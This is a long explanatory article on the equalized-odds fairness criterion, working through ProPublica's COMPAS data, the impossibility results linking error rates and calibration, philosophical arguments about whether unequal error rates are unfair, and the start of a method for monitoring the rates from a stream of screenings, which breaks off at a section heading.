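# Equalized odds: comparing true and false positive rates between groups, and estimating them from data that arrives over time

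## What does equalized odds require?

Equalized odds is a fairness criterion for systems that either flag a person or don't. For example, a court's risk tool flags defendants as likely to re-offend, and a bank's model flags applicants as likely to repay. The criterion concerns how the system's errors are distributed across groups, usually races or sexes. Among people whose cases turn out the same way, the system must flag each group at the same rate. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced the name in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, but researchers on educational and employment testing worked with similar criteria in the 1970s, according to the textbook chapter *Classification* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023). The chapter calls equalized odds "separation".

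### The two-by-two table

To check equalized odds, an auditor needs three facts about each person: their group (usually written A), whether the system flagged them (Ŷ = 1 if it did), and whether the outcome the system tries to predict happened (Y = 1 if it did). Flag and outcome together divide each group into four cells, and each rate that equalized odds compares is the count in one cell divided by a sum of cell counts.

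The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score from Northpointe that grades defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of re-offending. Broward County, Florida, uses it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes how the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of everyone the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the pretrial cases, and matched them by name and date of birth to criminal records up to April 1, 2016. Y = 1 means a new arrest within two years, which stands in for re-offending.

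COMPAS itself issues no yes-or-no verdict. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The reporters counted everything except "low" as higher risk, because the company's own guide for practitioners notes that medium and high scores draw more interest from supervision agencies. A flag therefore means a score of 5 or more out of 10. With that choice the counts for Black and white defendants are these:

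| Group and outcome | Low score, not flagged | Score of 5 or more, flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest (Y = 0) | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, new arrest (Y = 1) | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, no new arrest (Y = 0) | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, new arrest (Y = 1) | 461 | 505 | 966 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people flagged as higher risk among those who did not reoffend (Y = 0). It is 44.85% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795), nearly twice the 23.45% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The true positive rate (TPR) is the share flagged among those who did reoffend (Y = 1). It is 72.0% for Black defendants (1,369 of 1,901) and 52.3% for white defendants (505 of 966). The false negative rate is one minus the TPR, so 28.0% of Black defendants who reoffended had a low score, compared with 47.7% of white defendants who did. COMPAS does not satisfy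 equalized odds, because the FPR and the TPR each differ between the groups by about twenty percentage points.

The same table also gives the base rate and the positive predictive value (PPV). The base rate is the share of a whole group with Y = 1, which is 51.4% for Black defendants and 39.4% for white defendants. The PPV is the share of flagged people with Y = 1, which is 63.0% for Black defendants (1,369 out of 2,174) and 59.1% for white defendants (505 out of 854). The PPV is easy to confuse with the TPR because both have the same numerator, but the denominator is everyone flagged for the PPV and everyone with a new arrest for the TPR.

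That difference in denominators matters for this file. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had correctly left out people without a new arrest who were screened after April 1, 2014, too late for two years of follow-up, but had kept people screened in the same months who did have one. As a result, 998 of the file's 7,214 people are surplus re-offenders. Without them, the base rates drop to 43% and 30%, and the predictive values to 55% and 49%. The FPRs do not change, because nobody with Y = 0 is removed. The false negative rates barely change (27.9% and 48.8%), because the surplus re-offenders had much the same scores as the other re-offenders. Most of the literature still uses ProPublica's original counts, which are adequate for TPR and FPR but give base rates and predictive values that are too high.

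### The formal definition

Hardt and colleagues define equalized odds as a conditional independence: Ŷ and A are independent given Y. Once you know how a person's case turned out, learning the person's group does not help you guess whether the system flagged them. For a yes-or-no flag, a yes-or-no outcome and two groups, 0 and 1, this comes down to a pair of equations:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

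Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 0)

The upper line sets the TPRs equal across groups, and the lower line does the same for the FPRs. The independence form is more general because it also covers outcomes with more than two values and any number of groups. Under either form, a system may flag one group more often than another overall, as long as the difference is due entirely to the groups' different outcome rates.

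Each equation can also be used alone as a weaker criterion. Equal opportunity, which comes from the same 2016 paper, requires only equal TPRs. It was designed for cases where Y = 1 is the good outcome and the flag is a benefit. In the paper's credit example, Y = 1 means that a borrower did not default, and Ŷ = 1 means a loan. Equal opportunity then means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their race. It sets no condition on people who would default. On a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, a single cut-off of 620 fails this test because Black borrowers who would have repaid qualify much less often than white or Asian ones.

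With COMPAS the labels are reversed, because Y = 1 is an arrest and a flag can keep a person in jail. The people with the strongest claim to be left alone are those with Y = 0, and the one-sided criterion that protects them is equal FPR, known as predictive equality. Barocas and colleagues warn that this reversal often causes confusion. Readers need to know what Y = 1 stands for to interpret the statement that a system "satisfies equal opportunity".

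A predictor that is always right satisfies every version of the criterion. If Ŷ = Y, each group has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, however much the base rates differ. Hardt and colleagues see this as a main attraction, because a developer can move toward the criterion by making the system more accurate. But equal rates are no evidence that a system is any good, because worthless systems can have them too. A system that flags everybody has a TPR and an FPR of 1 in every group, one that flags nobody has both at 0, and one that flags by coin toss has both at one half.

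### Scores, cut-offs and the ROC curve

Most screening tools work as COMPAS does. They produce a score, and somebody turns it into a flag by choosing a cut-off, the score above which a person counts as flagged. ProPublica's cut-off is 4. A different cut-off gives a different pair of error rates, as Downey, in *Algorithmic Fairness*, a teaching notebook built on the ProPublica file, works out for all 7,214 defendants together:

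| Cut-off (flag if the score is above it) | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.4% | 90.5% |
| 2 | 55.1% | 81.5% |
| 3 | 43.3% | 72.9% |
| 4 | 32.3% | 62.6% |

A score's ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal processing) joins such pairs, plotted with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical. The curve starts at the lower left, where the cut-off is so high that nobody is above it, and ends at the upper right, where the cut-off is so low that everybody is above it. An uninformative score gives a straight diagonal between those corners, and a better score gives a curve that bows toward the upper left. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen person with Y = 1 has a higher score than a randomly chosen person with Y = 0, so it is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

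A score R satisfies equalized odds if R is independent of A given Y, and the flags produced by any cut-off then satisfy it too. On a plot with one ROC curve per group, this means that each cut-off must fall at the same point on every curve. Hardt and colleagues call such curves *identical*. They call curves *matching* if they only trace the same line, which is not enough for equalized odds.

COMPAS shows why the distinction is needed. Its curves for Black and white defendants almost match: Downey puts the areas at about 0.69 and 0.70, so the score ranks people about equally well within each group. They are nowhere near identical. A cut-off of 4 puts white defendants at an FPR of 23% and a TPR of 52%, and Black defendants much further up nearly the same line, at 45% and 72%. To give both groups the error rates of the whole population, the cut-off would have to be about 3.2 for white defendants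 and 5.1 for Black defendants. (Since the scores are whole numbers, a cut-off of 3.2 amounts to flagging everyone with a 5 or more and about four in five of those with a 4, chosen by lot.)

If one group has both a higher TPR and a higher FPR, as Black defendants do here, a common cut-off flags a larger share of that group whatever the outcome, and shifting that group's cut-off may close most of both gaps. If a group has a lower TPR and a higher FPR, the score separates its members less well. No cut-off for that group can then match the other group's rates, because lowering the FPR along a ROC curve never raises the TPR.

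### Demographic parity and calibration

Demographic parity requires equal flag rates, Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1), regardless of outcomes. COMPAS fails this too, since it flagged 58.8% of Black defendants and 34.8% of white defendants. Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity lets a lender choose borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it chooses the same percentage of each. They also object that it rules out the perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. In ProPublica's data, a perfect predictor would have flagged 51.4% of Black defendants and 39.4% of white defendants.

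A group's flag rate equals TPR × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate). If COMPAS had the overall population's TPR of 62.6% and FPR of 32.3% in both groups, it would flag 47.9% of Black defendants and 44.3% of white defendants. It would then satisfy equalized odds exactly and miss demographic parity by less than four percentage points.

Calibration requires people with the same score to have the same chance of Y = 1 in every group, whereas equalized odds compares how often people with the same outcome are flagged in each group. (Strict calibration also requires the score to equal that chance, so a scale from 1 to 10 would need relabelling.) COMPAS does well on calibration; among those with a score of 7, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants faced a new charge. Northpointe defended its product on this ground. Much of the dispute over COMPAS arises because an imperfect tool cannot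 in general have both equal error rates and equal predictive values when base rates differ.

Comparing men and women in the Broward file gives the opposite pattern. Their error rates are about the same, but the same score corresponds to different re-offending rates. Larson and colleagues estimate that 47.5% of women with a "high" rating re-offended within two years, against 61.2% of men. Downey (2025), in a companion notebook also titled *Algorithmic Fairness*, calculates that cut-offs of about 3.4 for men and 6.8 for women would equalize the predictive values, but the FPRs would then be 39% for men and 9% for women. An auditor who checked only error rates would have passed COMPAS on sex and failed it on race. Checking only calibration would have led to roughly the opposite conclusions.

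### Putting a number on the gap

No real system has exactly equal rates, so in practice we measure how unequal they are. The simplest measure is the difference between two groups' rates, which for COMPAS is 21.4 percentage points for FPRs and 19.7 for TPRs. "Gap" on its own means this difference. We can also use a ratio. COMPAS's higher FPR, 44.85%, is 1.91 times the lower one, 23.45%, which is why ProPublica wrote "nearly twice as likely".

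The difference and the ratio can move in opposite directions. When Larson and colleagues flagged only the "high" scores, 8 and above, the FPRs fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The difference shrank from 21 points to 11, but the ratio grew from about two to about three, so the stricter cut-off looks fairer by the difference and less fair by the ratio. The ratio also depends on whether one compares TPRs or false negative rates, although both describe the same people. The TPRs of 72.0% and 52.3% have a ratio of 1.38, and the corresponding false negative rates, 47.7% and 28.0%, have a ratio of 1.70, while the difference is 19.7 points in both cases.

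To turn a summary into a test, the auditor sets a tolerance, ε. Either the two rates may differ by at most ε, or the smaller rate must be at least 1 − ε times the larger. Barocas and colleagues give both forms for flag rates, and some authors link the ratio form with ε = 0.2 to the "80 percent rule" in American discrimination law. Both forms also work for TPRs and FPRs.

With more than two groups, the usual summary is the largest pairwise gap, which is the highest group's rate minus the lowest group's. The Broward sheriff's records use six racial categories, which make fifteen pairs, but only the highest and lowest rates are needed to find the largest gap. The larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap can then serve as a single figure for equalized odds, which is 21.4 points between Black and white defendants. Averaging the two gaps is riskier, since the average could look small when there is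 no TPR gap but a serious FPR gap.

### What the three columns leave out

All of these calculations use three columns of data: group, outcome, and flag or score. Hardt and colleagues call a criterion of this kind *oblivious*. It doesn't depend on which features went into the prediction or how the developer combined them, which is why ProPublica could audit a proprietary score from outside.

It is also a limit, which the 2016 paper shows with two invented cases. In the first, groups differ in their outcomes, and a feature such as a driving record is related to group only through the outcome. A score based on the driving record alone satisfies equalized odds, but the most accurate score also adds a term for the group itself, or for a surrogate such as the language a person speaks at home, and most people would call that profiling. In the second, a feature such as income differs between groups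 and determines each person's chance of repaying, with group membership adding no further information. The most accurate score is then income alone, which does not look like profiling.

Hardt and colleagues then choose the probabilities so that group, outcome and most accurate score have the same joint distribution in both cases. That score violates equalized odds by the same amount in both. No test that uses only these three columns can distinguish the profiling from the use of income, and they show that adding the features as further columns hardly helps unless somebody knows what the features mean or what causes what. They conclude that a violation is a reason for people who know the field to investigate further, and that neither passing nor failing proves anything about fairness.

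The paper also "ignore[s] the effect of finite sample perturbations" and treats the rates as known. It reasons that with two groups, two outcomes and two decisions, the joint distribution consists of eight numbers, which samples will estimate very accurately as long as groups and outcomes are reasonably balanced. That assumption is tolerable for a fixed dataset of several thousand defendants, but not for monitoring a tool from its first day of use. When the records contain only 20 white defendants with a new arrest, a single score on the other side of the cut-off changes that group's TPR by five percentage points.

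## Are unequal error rates unfair?

### The argument for equal rates

The case for equalized odds starts with the people a system misclassifies. A defendant who goes two years without a new arrest has done nothing to deserve a high risk score, yet COMPAS flagged 45% of such Black defendants and 23% of such white defendants. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan state the principle behind this complaint, which is that if two people from different groups go on to behave comparably, the procedure should treat them comparably.

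Unequal error rates can also lead to unequal penalties. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers a simple sentencing rule that gives everyone flagged the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not re-offend, the groups' average penalties then differ by the FPR gap times the difference between the two penalties. If the minimum is no jail and the maximum is twelve months, sentencing by COMPAS's flags would mean that Black defendants with no new arrest would get an average of 5.4 months, and white defendants with no new arrest 2.8.

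Criminal history accounts for only part of the difference. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a flag were more than 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and severity of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high.

Hardt and colleagues also argue that equalized odds gives lenders an incentive to improve their predictions for minority groups. A lender may predict badly for a minority because it has little data on that group, or because it chose features that suit the majority. Without a fairness rule, creditworthy members of the minority are refused loans as a result. Under equalized odds, the lender has to operate at error rates it can reach in every group, so it cannot profit from its better predictions for the majority. Poor predictions for the minority then reduce the lender's own profit,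 and the lender is the party able to collect better data. Until its predictions improve, the majority may get worse decisions.

### Northpointe's reply

ProPublica published its findings in May 2016. In July, Northpointe responded with a report by William Dieterich and colleagues, who argued that the reporters had compared the wrong quantities. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) describes Northpointe as starting from the scores and checking how well they predicted outcomes, and ProPublica as starting from the outcomes and looking back at the scores.

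COMPAS looks even-handed by Northpointe's measure, with predictive values of 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Anthony Flores and two co-authors similarly defended the tool by citing its calibration. Critics of ProPublica's analysis also said its cut-off of 4 was too low and proposed 7, but Chouldechova found large gaps in both error rates at 7 too.

Northpointe pointed out that one of ProPublica's models, a Cox regression, showed lower accuracy. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defended the model, arguing that it takes time into account and so could properly include people with less than two years of records.

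Northpointe's argument is persuasive on practical grounds. A judge deciding on release knows a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will re-offend. If a score of 7 meant a 60% risk for one racial group and a 40% risk for the other, the judge would have to look at race to interpret it.

Calling the predictive values "nearly equal" slightly overstates their similarity, since they are 55% and 49% in Barenstein's corrected data. Low scores were also less reliable for Black defendants, since 35% of Black defendants with a low score had a new arrest, compared with 29% of white defendants with a low score. Still, these differences are much smaller than the gaps in the error rates.

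### Why a tool cannot have both

Take a group of N people with base rate p. Then N × p of them have Y = 1, and the tool correctly flags N × p × TPR. The other N × (1 − p) have Y = 0, and the tool wrongly flags N × (1 − p) × FPR. The PPV is the share of flags that are correct, so the number of wrong flags for each correct one is (1 − PPV) / PPV. Writing the same ratio in terms of the error rates gives

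[(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × TPR] = (1 − PPV) / PPV

and solving for the FPR gives the identity that Chouldechova published:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and a TPR of 0.6 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.4. In the group with the higher base rate, the tool correctly flags 300 of the 500 people with Y = 1. Because its PPV is 0.6, it also wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people with Y = 0, so the FPR is 0.40. In the other group, it correctly flags 240 of the 400 people with Y = 1 and wrongly flags 160 of the 600 people with Y = 0, so the FPR is 0.27. When the PPV and the TPR are equal in both groups, this difference in FPR follows from the base rates rather than from a developer's choice.

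The identity implies that if the groups' base rates differ and the tool flags at least some people with Y = 1, then PPV, TPR and FPR can all be equal across the groups only if the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

Chouldechova uses the Broward data to show the effect of each choice. If we held the PPV for Black defendants at 59.1%, the figure for white defendants, and also lowered their FPR to the white level, their false negative rate would rise from 28% to around 70%. The tool would then miss most of the people it is meant to find. The alternative is to let the predictive values differ, for instance by using a separate cut-off for each group, which Chouldechova suggests may be preferable in at least some cases. If both groups had the whole population's TPR of 62.6% and FPR of 32.3%, the identity would give a PPV of 67% for Black defendants and 56% for white defendants. Equalized odds would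 therefore widen the gap in predictive values from four points to about eleven.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove a related result about risk scores before anyone picks a cut-off. They consider three conditions. The score must be calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 have Y = 1. People with Y = 1 must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people with Y = 0. These last two conditions are the counterparts of equal TPRs and equal FPRs. They show that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

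A short calculation shows why. In a group with base rate p, let m₁ be the average score of people with Y = 1 and m₀ the average score of people with Y = 0. The group's overall average is p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀, which equals m₀ + p × (m₁ − m₀). If m₁ and m₀ are the same in two groups, the groups' overall averages differ by the difference in base rates times (m₁ − m₀). But calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so the averages must differ by exactly the difference in base rates. If the base rates differ, m₁ − m₀ must therefore be 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, everyone with Y = 1 must then have a score of 1 and everyone with Y = 0 a score of 0.

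Equal base rates make it possible to meet the three conditions but do not guarantee it. One way to meet them is to give everyone the shared base rate as their score, but that score can't distinguish one person from another. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Their theorem applies however the scores are produced, whether by software or by a parole officer's judgment.

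Philosophers have since looked for weaker conditions than calibration that would avoid the conflict. One is base rate tracking, which requires only that differences between the groups' average scores match the differences between their base rates. The calculation above uses only this condition, and Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove that it conflicts with equalized odds too. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a condition called Spanning, which every calibrated score satisfies and which can hold together with equalized odds outside the trivial cases. But Spanning may not keep enough of what makes calibration attractive, because a judge who relies on a score of 7 wants it to mean the same thing for everyone.

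### One cut-off, different error rates

The impossibility results show that we have to give something up, but not what. A common argument for giving up equal error rates is that error rates can differ between groups even when a tool applies the same standard to everyone. The made-up example below has two groups of 100 people. Each person's risk is either 20% or 60%, and the tool estimates it exactly and flags everyone whose risk is above 35%.

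| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 20% risk, not flagged | 50 | 75 |
| People with a 60% risk, flagged | 50 | 25 |
| People with Y = 1 | 40 | 30 |
| People with Y = 0 | 60 | 70 |
| TPR | 75% (30 of 40) | 50% (15 of 30) |
| FPR | 33% (20 of 60) | 14% (10 of 70) |
| PPV | 60% | 60% |

Group A's FPR is more than twice group B's, much as in the COMPAS data, although two people with the same risk always get the same decision. The rates differ because more of group A's members have a 60% risk, and 40% of people at that level have Y = 0.

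This problem is called inframarginality. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Goel and colleagues, 2018) brought it into the debate about algorithms from earlier research on police searches. The "margin" is the cut-off. To check whether a tool holds two groups to the same standard, we would compare the people just above and just below the cut-off in each group. Error rates instead average over everybody, including people far from the cut-off, so they also depend on how risk is distributed in each group.

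Equalizing the FPRs in the example would mean applying different standards to the two groups. To raise group B's rate to 33%, the tool would have to flag about 17 people with a 20% risk while flagging no one in group A with that risk. To lower group A's rate to 14%, it would have to leave about 29 people with a 60% risk unflagged while flagging everyone in group B with that risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also warn that formal criteria can hurt the groups they are supposed to protect. In their college admissions example, several popular criteria produce a class that is both less diverse and less academically prepared than the college could otherwise have admitted. In the abstract of the talk *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Goel favors treating people of similar risk similarly.

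The argument assumes that the risks are accurate, but a person's "risk" is always relative to the information the tool has. Suppose the developer stops collecting useful data on group A, so that the tool can only give each member the group's average risk of 40%. The score is still calibrated, since 40% of the people with that score do have Y = 1. But everyone in group A is now above the 35% cut-off, so the group's FPR rises from 33% to 100%. The tool now flags fifty people whose risk we know to be 20%, because the developer was careless. Comparing error rates would reveal this problem, but checking calibration would not. Goel concedes the general point in the same abstract, which says that calibration is desirable but gives little assurance that decisions are equitable.

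### Coins and term papers

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that unequal error rates are not unfair, even when base rates are equal. He imagines people who are each randomly given a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the number on each person's coin as the risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. No algorithm could predict better, and this one ignores which room each person is in.

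Room A holds 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B holds 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land in line with their labels, ten people in each room get heads, but the FPR is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the false negative rates are 10% and 40%. Room B has higher error rates because its coins are closer to even and so harder to predict. Hedden concludes that fairness can't require equal error rates, since a perfectly fair algorithm violates them. The predictive values also differ, at 75% and 60%, so the example counts equally against the measure Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. Hedden considers eleven criteria and rejects all except calibration within groups.

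The logic is hard to dispute, because one counterexample shows that a condition isn't necessary. It is less clear how far the argument applies to COMPAS. Hedden grants that rooms are unlike races, because nobody has oppressed the people in room B and being in room B does not affect anyone's coin. *People Are Not Coins*, a direct reply summarized by its authors for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, accepts that the criteria are not necessary for every automated system but argues that they may be for some of the most widely used ones. One difference is that the label on a coin gives the chance for that coin, whereas a recidivism score is based on what happened to other people with similar records.

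Other critics dispute the exception for calibration. Hu (2025), whose argument appears in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that a score calibrated for one pair of groups will not be calibrated for every other group its subjects belong to, unless it is perfectly accurate. The same score can therefore mean different things for people in different groups. COMPAS, for example, is roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, observes that we do not consider a lack of calibration unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring, and doubts that algorithms should be different. If these critics are right, calibration has no special status, and Hedden's argument leaves us without any purely statistical test of fairness.

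Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, criticizes equal FPRs in particular, using an example about grading. A course has two discussion sections of 30 students. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In Section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. In each section, one in five of the Bs the lecturer gives should have been an A. That makes 2 wrong Bs out of 10 in Section 1 and 4 out of 20 in Section 2. The wrong Bs are 10% of the papers that deserved an A in Section 1 (2 of 20) and 40% in Section 2 (4 of 10).

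A student in Section 2 who wrongly got a B complains that this was four times as likely to happen to them as to a deserving student in Section 1. Long replies that the student has no reason to prefer Section 1, because the lecturer would have graded the paper by the same rubric there. If the lecturer had been a little harsher on Section 1, giving 12 Bs of which 3 were wrong, the error rate for its deserving students would still be only 15%, yet the student would be better off in Section 2. Long argues that nobody can complain that a difference is unfair if it gives nobody a reason to prefer the other group.

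Long also explains why equal FPRs seem fair to so many people. Suppose 50 men and 100 women all qualify for a trip, the organizer knows this, and 30 of them have to stay at home. A fair lottery gives each person the same one-in-five chance of exclusion, so the rates are equal for men and women. A judge, however, does not know who will re-offend. Long argues that when decision makers have only probabilities, fairness means weighing the risk of each kind of error the same way for everyone, which normally means using the same cut-off.

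The grading example assumes that A-worthy papers in Section 2 look more like B papers than those in Section 1 do. If they looked alike and the lecturer used one rubric, the same share would get a B in both sections, rather than 10% in one and 40% in the other. Long is right that moving one student's paper to the other section would not change its grade. But we would still want to know why good papers from Section 2 look worse. Perhaps the students who wrote them made more slips. Or perhaps the rubric marks down a dialect that more of them speak, in which case the whole section has grounds for complaint, and we found the problem through the gap in error rates.

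The same is true of COMPAS, which does not take race as an input. Its FPRs can differ only because, on the features it uses, Black defendants who will not re-offend look more like people who will. One of those features is very likely the number of prior arrests, which depends on where the police patrol as well as on what people do.

### A gap as evidence

Hellman defends error rates on roughly these grounds, starting from the difference between what we should believe and what we should do. A paediatrician who hears that a bat got into a baby's room may think rabies very unlikely and still recommend the injections, because an untreated case is fatal. Predictive values help a decision maker know what to believe about a person with a given score. Hellman thinks fairness between groups is mostly about how we act, and how we act depends on how we weigh the two kinds of error.

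She therefore compares the ratio of the FPR to the false negative rate in each group. For COMPAS the ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. On its face, the tool accepts wrongful flags in order to catch re-offenders when the defendant is Black, and does the reverse when the defendant is white. A jury that convicted Black defendants on the balance of probabilities and white defendants only beyond reasonable doubt would show a similar pattern. (Equal ratios are a weaker requirement than equalized odds. A tool with error rates of 10% and 20% in one group and 20% and 40% in the other has equal ratios, but makes twice as many errors of each kind in the second group.)

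Hellman then admits that this appearance is misleading, for the reason Corbett-Davies and colleagues give: a single standard produces different ratios when the groups' risks differ. She therefore claims that a gap is a reason to look into where the difference in base rates came from, not that it is unfair in itself. The recorded outcomes may be wrong in a way that disadvantages one group, as when police arrest Black offenders more readily than white ones. Or the records may be accurate but reflect an earlier injustice. If leaving school early predicts re-offending, and Black defendants left early because their schools were bad, then a tool that uses schooling disadvantages them a second time, which Hellman calls compounding injustice. She takes a large gap as a reason to spend more on checking the data and to hesitate before using the score.

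This position is fairly close to that of her opponents. Hedden allows that violating a criterion may be some evidence of unfairness, and Long allows that unequal FPRs can be a sign of bad calibration or of underlying inequality. Fleisher generalizes this idea in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, arguing that the main problems with statistical criteria arise because people treat them as necessary or sufficient conditions for fairness rather than as evidence. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry, Babic and Johnson King (2025) hold that fairness requires caring equally about each group, and they take unequal ratios of false positives to false negatives as *prima facie* evidence that someone does not.

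The remaining disagreement is about how strong the evidence of unfairness is, and that varies from case to case. A gap in error rates between two randomly filled rooms is no evidence of unfairness, but a gap between racial groups in arrest data is some evidence, because we already have reasons to distrust both the arrests and the conditions that led to them. The evidence is stronger if the tool could easily do better. Lazar and Stone (2023), also discussed in the encyclopedia entry, call a model unfair when it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developer could improve it without unreasonable losses for others. The careless developer above meets this condition, and Hardt and colleagues' point about incentives applies here too. None of this proves that COMPAS is unfair, but its calibration is not enough to show that it is fair.

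### When a flag helps and when it harms

How much each error rate matters depends on what happens to the people flagged. Long describes how the costs of errors determine the cut-off. In the simplest case, where correct decisions cost nothing, we should flag a person when their risk exceeds

cost of a wrong flag / (cost of a wrong flag + cost of a missed case)

The jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the cut-off is 10/11, or about 91%. But Chouldechova cites estimates for risk assessment in criminal justice that treat a missed re-offender as 2.6 to 15 times as bad as a wrong flag, which puts the cut-off between 28% and 6%. With a cut-off that low, most flags may well be wrong, so it matters a great deal who is flagged.

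For a comparison between groups, the rate to look at first is usually the one for the people with the strongest claim against an error:

| Use | Y = 1 | A flag brings | Worst error for the person | Rate to compare first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial detention | New arrest | Jail | Jail for someone who would not have re-offended | FPR |
| Airport security | Carries a weapon | A search | A search of a harmless traveller | FPR |
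| Lending | Repays the loan | A loan | Refusal of someone who would have repaid | TPR |
| Disease screening | Has the disease | Treatment | No treatment for someone who is ill | TPR |
| Support for defendants | New arrest | Help to stay out of trouble | No help for someone who needed it | TPR |

The table covers only the people the system scores. Missed cases in detention and airport security can lead to other people's deaths, and some legal scholars would count that harm too. Aziz Huq, for example, argues that we should judge a criminal justice tool by its effects on a minority as a whole, including the potential victims of crime. Hellman answers that a benefit to other Black people does not make up for unfair treatment of the Black defendants the tool scores.

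American federal courts use a risk score called the PCRA, which Chouldechova mentions, to decide who gets support meant to reduce re-offending. If Broward County used COMPAS in this way, white defendants would have the stronger complaint about error rates, because their false negative rate is higher. Long raises a similar case as an objection, in which people at high risk receive a cash payment. Equalizing the FPRs would then require a higher cut-off for Black defendants, and some of them would lose the money while white defendants at the same risk received it. Comparing TPRs leads to the same problem, because COMPAS's TPR is also higher for Black defendants. Closing either gap means flagging fewer Black defendants or more white ones, which eases the burden on Black defendants if flagged people are jailed but removes their advantage if flagged people are helped.

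## How are the rates computed from a stream of screenings?

ProPublica counted once, from a finished file, after Broward County had already used the scores on thousands of people. To notice a gap sooner, a county has to update the same counts as screenings and arrests come in.

Most fairness software does not compute the rates from a stream. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that AIF360 and Fairlearn, two free toolkits, give only a snapshot of a model's fairness. A 2017 checklist of 28 tests for putting machine-learning systems into production includes seven for monitoring, none of them about fairness. Some commercial services do update their measures as data arrives. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, for example, recomputes its bias measures for each scheduled window of data.

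*Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that updates the rates as records arrive. The researchers wrote it in RTLola, a language for checking systems while they run. Engineers have also used RTLola on unmanned aircraft, but readers don't need to know the language to follow the method.

### From a log to separate trials

The monitor reads a log with two kinds of entry. A SCREEN entry gives a person's ID number, group and score. A RECIDIVISM entry gives only the ID number of a person who has re-offended. The log below is invented, though its first four entries follow an illustration in the paper.

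| Day | Entry | Person | Group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | SCREEN | 0 | A | 8 |
| 0 | SCREEN | 1 | B | 3 |
| 1 | RECIDIVISM | 1 | | |
| 1 | SCREEN | 2 | B | 7 |
| 5 | SCREEN | 3 | A | 2 |
| 6 | SCREEN | 4 | B | 9 |
| 8 | SCREEN | 5 | B | 1 |
| 90 | RECIDIVISM | 4 | | |
| 300 | RECIDIVISM | 0 | | |
| 740 | RECIDIVISM | 2 | | |

A true positive rate describes many people, but the log is one long sequence that mixes their histories. Baumeister and colleagues separate them by stating in advance which entries depend on each other. For COMPAS, two entries are dependent if they have the same identification number. This rule divides the log into sets of entries, one per person, called *trials*. Person 1's trial consists of a screening with a score of 3 and a new offence the next day. The screening entry contains the group and the score, and the offence entry contains the outcome, so the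 monitor can connect them only through the identification number.

From each trial the monitor reads off the person's group, whether the score was above the cut-off, and whether a new offence followed within 730 days. Person 2 re-offends 739 days after the screening, so Y = 0 for that person. (The paper's worked formula for this condition has the label "FPR part", but it compares people who did re-offend, so it is the TPR half of equalized odds.)

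The ratio computed from such trials reliably gets closer to the true rate only if the trials are independent. The paper assumes that the outcome of one screening does not affect another. That is plausible for most defendants, though two people arrested together may well re-offend together. It is false for a university course with twelve places, because accepting one student leaves one fewer place for the rest.

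When screenings are grouped by person, all of a defendant's screenings belong to the same trial. If one score is low and another is high, the paper's formal definition treats the defendant as flagged, because one high score is enough. An auditor could reasonably use the first screening instead, as long as the rule is the same for every group.

### Four counters per group
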